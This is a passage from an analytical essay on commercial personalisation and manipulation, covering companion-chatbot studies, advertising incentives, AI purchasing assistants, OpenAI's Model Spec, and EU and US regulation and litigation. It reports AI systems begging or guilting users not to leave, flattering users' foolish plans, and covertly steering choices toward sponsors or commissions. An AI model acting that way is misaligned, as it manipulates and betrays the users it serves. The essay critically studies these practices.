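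De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie's reply varied at random. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When Jessie said there was one more thing to say before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When Jessie begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds. The researchers report up to 14 times more engagement, but the increase is that large mainly because people did so little after a plain farewell, and the most effective tactic kept them for only 82 seconds longer.

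They stayed mostly out of curiosity or irritation, and the study found no sign that enjoyment kept them there. In the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had claimed to be holding them by the arm. The participants had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year might find it much harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore such tactics.

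The tactics could also hurt the firm. In a final experiment, they made people see the app as more manipulative and more open to legal trouble, and say they were more likely to abandon it and criticise it to others. These were only stated intentions, and people often keep apps they complain about. Needy and coercive replies provoked the worst reactions. The reply that held people longest was neither needy nor coercive, so a company that removed the replies its users resented most might well keep it.

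Begging someone to stay is open influence, so it poses the same problem for Susser and colleagues as the father who made his daughter feel guilty about New York. They could reply that software's claim to need a person is false and deceives anyone who believes it. Noggle's later account covers more of the cases because it includes pressure that makes people act against their better judgement. The audit can't establish whether the companies designed these replies or whether they came from training on fiction and past chats. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, as the researchers had predicted, so companies can evidently avoid them.

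### Does a subscription remove the incentive?

A company that charges its users a fixed fee does not need to satisfy advertisers, and it must pay for the computing power used by every extra message. Suppose each message costs one cent to answer. One company charges users $20 a month, and another charges them nothing and earns two cents a message from advertisements.

| Monthly profit per user | 300 messages | 900 messages |
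|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $17 | $11 |
| Advertising | $3 | $9 |

These invented figures show why the second company would want to prolong conversations and the first would not. But the first company also earns more the longer people keep paying. It earns $102 if the lighter user cancels after six months, and $132 if the heavier user grows attached to the chatbot and stays for a year. A subscription therefore weakens the motive to waste people's time but leaves a motive to make them dependent. A company whose chatbot is useful enough to keep subscribers for a year would earn the same money honestly, so nobody could tell from its accounts whether subscribers stayed because the chatbot was useful or because they had become dependent on it.

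The audit of companion apps gives the incentive premise some support, but it doesn't show that advertising is to blame. The three apps with advertisements produced manipulative farewells 43% of the time on average, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.ai, which sold extras but had no advertisements. Yet Chai, one of the three with advertisements, had the lowest rate of all five apps. With so few apps, the difference in averages could easily have other causes.

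ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, when it praised users' foolish plans, is a clearer warning because it came nine months before the first advertisement and no one had paid for it. OpenAI had rewarded the model for replies that users liked, and a subscription business has a strong incentive to do the same. Removing advertisers removes one conflict of interest, but users' wish for approval can still conflict with their welfare.

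Advertising does add a conflict of interest, though the sums are small so far. In August, OpenAI put ChatGPT's advertising income at $1 billion a year. More than a billion people were using the service each week, so that was about a dollar a year per user. In most campaigns, advertisers paid by the click or had the system aim for an outcome such as a sale. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent and puts trust ahead of revenue. Even if that policy is sincere, it will be harder to keep if advertising becomes a large share of the company's income.

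### Assistants that choose for people

The critics' argument applies less clearly to an assistant that makes purchases. Suppose a man asks his assistant to book a room for under $150. Two equally good rooms are available, at $120 and $145, and the assistant books the $145 room, whose hotel pays the assistant's maker a commission. The man is $25 worse off, but nobody influenced his choice between the rooms, because the assistant chose for him. If manipulation is hidden influence on a person's decision-making, he could have been manipulated only in his earlier decision to trust the assistant, which he might not have made if he had known about the commission.

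Disloyalty describes the wrong better. People have long relied on brokers, lawyers and doctors who know more than they do, and they ask these professionals to act in the client's interest. Zuboff made a similar comparison in her reply to Varian. For assistants that act, the wrongness premise still holds almost entirely, even where the classification premise doesn't apply.

A loyal assistant could also do a lot to protect its user from manipulation. It could read the thousand contracts that came with a thermostat, or point out that a shop has been claiming to have "only three left" for a month. Salvi and colleagues accept that such a system could flag misleading claims and recommend what suits the customer instead of what earns the retailer most. Users can already get a little of this protection from ChatGPT by sharing an advertisement with it and asking questions. In the experiment by Tang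 and colleagues, several people told the chatbot to stop advertising. GPT-4o tended to prioritise the user's request, while the older GPT-3.5 struggled to comply.

This is the best reply to the critics, because it starts from their own premises. An assistant that knows when someone is tired, lonely or short of money can warn them before they buy. But whoever controls the assistant could change how it uses that intimate knowledge, as the protein powder company could with Maya's app. Users would also find it hard to tell whether an assistant was acting in their interest. In the e-book experiment, people were more satisfied with every version of the chatbot than with the search page, including the versions that were secretly selling to them.

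### The developers' own rules

Some companies publish rules for how their models should treat people. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection of the spec explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want.

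A model that followed these rules would not beg users to stay, and it would use what it remembers for the purpose that critics say companies neglect. That is a higher standard than most companies have set for their feeds, but it is still an aim. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the document solid but close to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

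Advertising and sales raise many difficult cases. Under the Spec, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within whatever the developer allows. A bookshop that builds an assistant on OpenAI's model can reasonably tell it to recommend only books the shop sells. It is much less clear whether the shop may tell it to describe some of those books less warmly than others, even if every sentence it writes is true.

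In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues gave instructions of this kind to five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They found no significant difference in how well the models sold the sponsored books, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both published rules of conduct. The experiment came before OpenAI's update, so it doesn't show whether the new Spec works better. Repeating it with a model trained on the new Spec would be a cheap way to find out.

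## What laws and redesigns would address the problem

A company can abandon its own rules when they become expensive, so critics of personalisation also want laws. Each premise of their argument supports a different kind of law. Legislators can ban manipulation, limit what firms know about people, restrict the features that keep people online, take away the profit, or make firms legally responsible for their users' interests. Engineers can also change what a feed rewards.

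### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act turns something like the classification premise into law. The Act's two relevant bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. A company that breaks either risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, but only if they meet three further conditions. The system must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and the result must be significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

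Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. Here too, the system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A feed that carries offers from an online casino can illustrate how these bans would apply. The feed's software learns from clicks that a hypothetical user, Leo, takes up the offers when he is feeling low, which it detects from late-night scrolling and unanswered messages. It starts to show him the offers at those times. Nobody at the company knows about the pattern, and Leo loses €3,000 in two months.

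| | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) | Susser and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the influence must involve | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | A listed vulnerability | Concealment |
| Must anyone intend it? | No | No | Yes |
| Must behaviour change? | Yes | Yes, or that must be the aim | No, but it must affect how the person decides |
| Must there be harm? | Significant harm, actual or likely | Significant harm, actual or likely | No |
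| Leo's feed | Covered if the timing changed his decisions | Covered only if his condition is on the list | Not covered until somebody at the company knows |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques applies even when a company did not intend to manipulate anyone. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, also accept that a system can learn such techniques in training. The Act therefore covers unintended manipulation, which the hidden-influence definition misses.

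It is harder to prove that the timing changed what Leo did. Suppose the feed treats 100,000 users as it treats him, and the company shows a random half of them the same number of offers at random times. If 6% of those who get the timed offers deposit money with the casino, against 4% of the others, the timing caused about 1,000 of the 3,000 deposits in the first group. Nobody could tell which 1,000, so Leo could not prove he was among them. A regulator would have an easier task, because Article 5(1)(a) also covers distorting the behaviour of a group.

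Article 5(1)(b), the rule on exploiting vulnerabilities, is an imperfect fit for Leo. Lasting depression could count as a disability, and heavy debt as an economic situation, but the guidelines exclude states that anyone may experience, such as loneliness. They add that exploiting these states may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). If two users lost the same amount on the same bad night, Article 5(1)(b) would cover only the one with a long-term illness or money troubles.

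In other cases the Act is narrower than the philosophers' definition. Susser and colleagues condemn timing a psychiatrist's advertisements to the hours when depressed people feel worst, but the Act would probably allow it because an appointment with a psychiatrist rarely does significant harm. The Act would also allow Maya's fitness app. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Most of what the critics object to in ordinary feeds would remain legal because the harm to each user is small. It is much less clear whether ten million losses of €5 amount to significant harm to a group.

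### Limits on data and on interfaces

The EU's Digital Services Act addresses the knowledge and capability premises. It forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. They also may not target advertisements using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, or show profiled advertisements to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling.

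The rule on sensitive data would protect Leo if the platform had labelled him as depressed, but it only found a link between scrolling at night and clicking on casino offers. The simulated chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study similarly identified susceptible users by their favourite colour. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal sensitive information, so a regulator could argue that the scrolling data revealed Leo's health. But almost any record of behaviour reveals something about health when a firm has enough of it. A court would therefore end most profiled advertising if it accepted the argument in full, but rejecting it would leave Leo without protection.

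Rules on data also have no effect on tactics that don't need data. The companion apps that sent pleading messages to departing users had almost no data about them. Rules on interfaces do cover such tactics, and they are easier to enforce because an inspector can see the same screen as the user. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because its paid blue ticks misled people into thinking it had verified the accounts, a deception that was the same for every user.

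The right to a feed without profiling does little for users if the choice is hard to find or doesn't last. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the one without profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep users' choice in place.

The DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces also has a large gap, because it covers only online platforms and does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026, would extend the ban to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would blacklist specific tricks, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts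 to make people reverse a decision, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, which would apply 12 months after coming into force.

The draft law leaves out the rule that would have helped Leo most, a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment included this ban. The draft bans advertising based on profiling only where it uses sensitive data or targets minors.

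The draft does change the legal meaning of vulnerability, adding to the existing list of infirmity, age and credulity any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, which moves the law towards the view of Helberger and colleagues. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, is less satisfied. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she points out that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can all change how a person responds to commercial pressure. The new test would probably cover bereavement but might not cover an ordinary bad night.

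The draft also bans personalised prices based on profiling, but only where they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out, which protects privacy but also lets a firm avoid the ban by not asking. New York State relies on disclosure instead. Since November 2025, most businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price have had to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The notice doesn't show whether customers are paying more or less than anyone else, which they would need to know to decide whether to shop elsewhere.

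### Addictive design in court

Courts have tested a version of the effect premise, although plaintiffs have mostly complained about lost time and poor mental health rather than changed opinions or purchases. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial and both companies have appealed.

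Her lawyers focused on design because Section 230, a provision of American law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. They argued that features such as autoplay lead people to use a service for longer and less deliberately. The companies' lawyers repeatedly asked whether the complaint was really about content. Design and content are hard to separate in practice, since autoplay doesn't keep people watching if they dislike the next video. In principle, though, a platform can isolate the effect of autoplay by showing the same videos with it on and off and measuring the difference.

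Personalised ranking is a harder case than autoplay because it is a design feature that chooses content. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. Earlier that year the US Supreme Court had said that a platform's choices about what to include in a feed can be expression protected by the Constitution. The majority expressly did not decide whether this applies to an algorithm that responds only to how users behave. A feed like Leo's, which chooses content based only on his clicks, is close to that, so it may have less constitutional protection than a feed with editorial standards.

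The verdict is limited evidence for the effect premise. The civil jury decided what probably happened to one person, not the average effect across users, and it did not have to separate personalisation from the other features. The verdict does suggest that the experiments on average users may have missed people whom a platform badly affects. Thousands of similar cases are pending.

In August 2026, Meta settled a larger case with 52 attorneys general of American states and territories for up to $17.1 billion, before a jury could decide it and while denying the allegations (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute calculates that a separate agreement in Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion (*Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). The multistate sum is roughly one month of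 Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

The settlement includes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 (ABC News, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). Meta also agreed to stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays and to limit features such as "like" counts that encourage teenagers to compare themselves with others (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). These measures, which do nothing for adults, limit the feed's effect without changing how it works. A teenager could still spend the two hours watching clips chosen to exploit an anxiety about weight, unless Meta's promised controls on harmful material catch them.

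European regulators have gone further and challenged how content is ranked. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok might have to change its basic design, including the recommender. TikTok can contest the finding, which is a formal accusation and does not establish a breach.

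The Digital Fairness Act would take a milder approach to the same features. Sibony and colleagues note that it treats choosing to keep using a service as a commercial decision, so consumer law could apply even when nobody buys anything. But Domínguez de Olazábal finds that for features such as autoplay and engagement streaks, it mainly requires companies to let users turn them off.

### Removing the profit

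If firms steer people's behaviour because it is profitable, legislators could make it unprofitable. In 2022, Democrats in the US Congress introduced the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, which would have prohibited most advertising targeted using personal data. The bill, which never became law, would still have allowed advertisers to target broad locations, such as a town, and to match advertisements to the page a person was reading.

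Estimates of how much tracking adds to advertising revenue differ widely. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found in 2020 that advertisements shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting sold for 52% less than comparable advertisements shown to people who had not. Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied a large media company and estimated that tracking visitors raised its advertising revenue by only about 4%. Neither figure is an estimate of what would happen under a ban. When a few people opt out, advertisers can spend their money on everyone else, but under a ban they would have nobody else to track. Some of the money would return to untargeted advertisements and raise their price.

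Such a ban would weaken the incentive to build profiles, and with it much of the market in data that Zuboff describes. Platforms would still earn more when people click more, so they would still have a motive to keep people scrolling. The ban also relies on the page a person is reading revealing less about them than their profile does. That is true of a newspaper's sports section but not of a chatbot conversation. If Leo told a chatbot that he felt worthless and wanted to win his money back, an advertiser could target him using that conversation alone. A ban written for websites would need separate rules for chatbot conversations.

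Zuboff's proposal to abolish the secret extraction of behavioural data would go further, because a firm can't sell or exploit data it has never collected. But some uses of the same data protect people. Britain's gambling regulator requires online casinos to monitor customers' behaviour for signs of harm, such as chasing losses, and to step in. A ban would need an exception for this, and a casino allowed to collect the data for protection could be tempted to use them for marketing. A ban would also not affect companies that profit from users' dependence without selling data, such as a companion app funded by subscriptions.

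### Duties to the user

The wrongness premise suggests regulating the relationship between firm and user, as the law does with doctors and lawyers. Susser starts from Robert Goodin's principle that if one person's interests are vulnerable to another's choices, the other has a special responsibility to protect them. Designers of choice architectures have this power over users, so they also have this responsibility. Susser doubts they will meet it voluntarily, because their interests often conflict with users', their influence is hard to detect, and large teams build these products, so perhaps no one person feels responsible for the result.

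This is why he demands that systems "beyond any doubt" advance users' interests. Leo's casino offers would plainly fail that test, and no one would have to prove intent, concealment or a listed vulnerability. But most other products would fail it too, so a workable law would need a lower standard, such as a duty not to act against a user's interests in ways the firm knew about or should have discovered. That duty would still cover Leo's case, because the company could have found the pattern by checking when its casino offers succeeded.

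In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin set out a similar idea, calling companies that collect data from people who must trust them "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act for another's benefit, as a trustee does. Balkin argues that online companies owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though weaker ones than a doctor owes a patient. They could still make money from data, but not by betraying the trust that led people to hand it over. His reasons were partly constitutional. American courts are wary of laws that restrict what companies do with information, but they have long allowed the state to stop a lawyer from exploiting a client's secrets.

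In their reply, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen point out that directors of American companies already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and that a platform that earns its money from behavioural advertising can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. Doctors may have conflicts of interest too, but they don't earn a living by selling other people access to their patients. Khan and Pozen therefore think Balkin's proposal is either too weak to change the business or strong enough to end it, and that he doesn't make clear which he intends. They also worry that it would make dominant platforms look respectable and distract legislators from breaking them up.

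Balkin answers that directors must always pursue profit within the law, so a new duty to users would take priority, as pollution laws do. That deals with the conflict between duties but not with how demanding the duty to users should be. A moderate version could still be useful. It could allow a platform to choose advertisements based on a user's interests but forbid it to time them to the user's distress. The duty is an even better fit for assistants that make purchases, such as the one that booked the more expensive hotel room for a commission.

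Loyalty to users does not protect anyone else, however. A perfectly loyal company might show an angry partisan all the hostile posts he wants, and so harm the people the posts are about. Loyalty also would not reduce the power that worries Benn and Lazar, since a company that holds a billion people's data is still very powerful even if it serves them faithfully. Khan and Pozen's structural remedies address that complaint more directly.

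### Ranking by what people say they want

Platforms could also keep personalisation but change its goal. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this idea in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they collected posts from the Twitter feeds of about 800 people. For each person they compared the posts Twitter's engagement-based ranking put first with the newest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated each post and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

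| Political posts that | Engagement ranking | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| Expressed hostility to the other side | 46% | 38% |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not the political posts it chose for them. The researchers then reordered the same posts by what each person had said they wanted, which reduced anger, partisanship and hostility to the other side. But people were also less keen on posts from their political opponents, so the new order risked showing them more posts from people who agreed with them.

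A platform couldn't ask about every post. It would question a small sample of users and train a model to predict everyone's answers, just as it predicts clicks. It could then add the prediction to its usual score. In the earlier example from X, post B scored 0.17 on likes and replies and post A scored 0.10. Suppose the viewer has a 20% chance of wanting more posts like B and a 70% chance of wanting more like A. With a weight of w on that answer, A ranks first when:

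0.10 + 0.70w > 0.17 + 0.20w

This is true for any weight above 0.14. But the company chooses the weight, so a rule that only required it to consider stated preferences would achieve little if the company set the weight at 0.01.

The study has limits as a guide to policy. Nobody used the reordered feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed, felt better or changed their answers after a month. What people say they want can also be misleading. Someone may ask for more foreign news because they would like to be someone who reads it, and then skip every article. Answers may also depend on when the platform asks, since Leo might accept more casino offers at midnight and refuse them at breakfast. Still, ranking by stated preference directly addresses the gap between what holds people's attention and what they endorse. A feed could still change people's stated wishes and then satisfy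 them. Penalising a system for shifting users' preferences, as Carroll and colleagues proposed, would address that separate problem.

### Disclosure, defaults and bans

Lawmakers often prefer disclosure because it leaves everyone free to choose. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are targets of manipulation is not enough to neutralise it. People would also need to know who is manipulating them, how and why. A notice short enough to read would leave most of this out. More basically, the company behind Leo's feed can't disclose a tactic it has not discovered. In the experiments, labels and warnings sometimes weakened persuasion but rarely removed it, which also suggests that disclosure is not enough.

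Disclosure works better when it goes to regulators or researchers who have the time and data to test a system. Susser's demand for full disclosure makes most sense for this audience. He also proposes that designers sometimes make a system's workings visible to users. A message on Leo's screen saying "You usually see these offers after midnight" would tell him more than a privacy policy, but he would learn to dismiss such messages if they appeared all day.

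Domínguez de Olazábal fears that companies will treat the Digital Fairness Act's off switches like cookie banners, making them tiresome to use and then blaming the law. The Commission considered requiring firms to leave attention-maximising features off until a user turned them on, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She replies that 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted to opt in to such features. Those respondents answered a public consultation and already favoured action, so we can't infer from this figure what most users want.

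The case against broad bans is that people would lose things they value. Someone who follows 2,000 accounts may need ranking to find a sister's wedding photographs, and a small shop with an unusual product may not be able to afford to advertise to everyone. In the 2020 election experiments, people with newest-first feeds saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. The harm from addictive and manipulative design could also be modest for each person. The Commission estimates that its proposals would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. People like Leo may lose much more than that, but an average this small is a weak reason to take ranked feeds away from everyone.

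Turning a feature off by default restricts people less than banning it, because anyone who wants it can turn it back on. This suits autoplay and streaks, which users can try with and without and judge for themselves. It does not suit casino offers timed to a user's mood, because few people would knowingly turn them on, and those who did might be the ones harmed most. A narrow ban on timing casino offers to users' distress would protect these people without affecting harmless personalisation, such as showing people recipes or wedding photographs, though regulators would need access to the platforms' data to enforce it.
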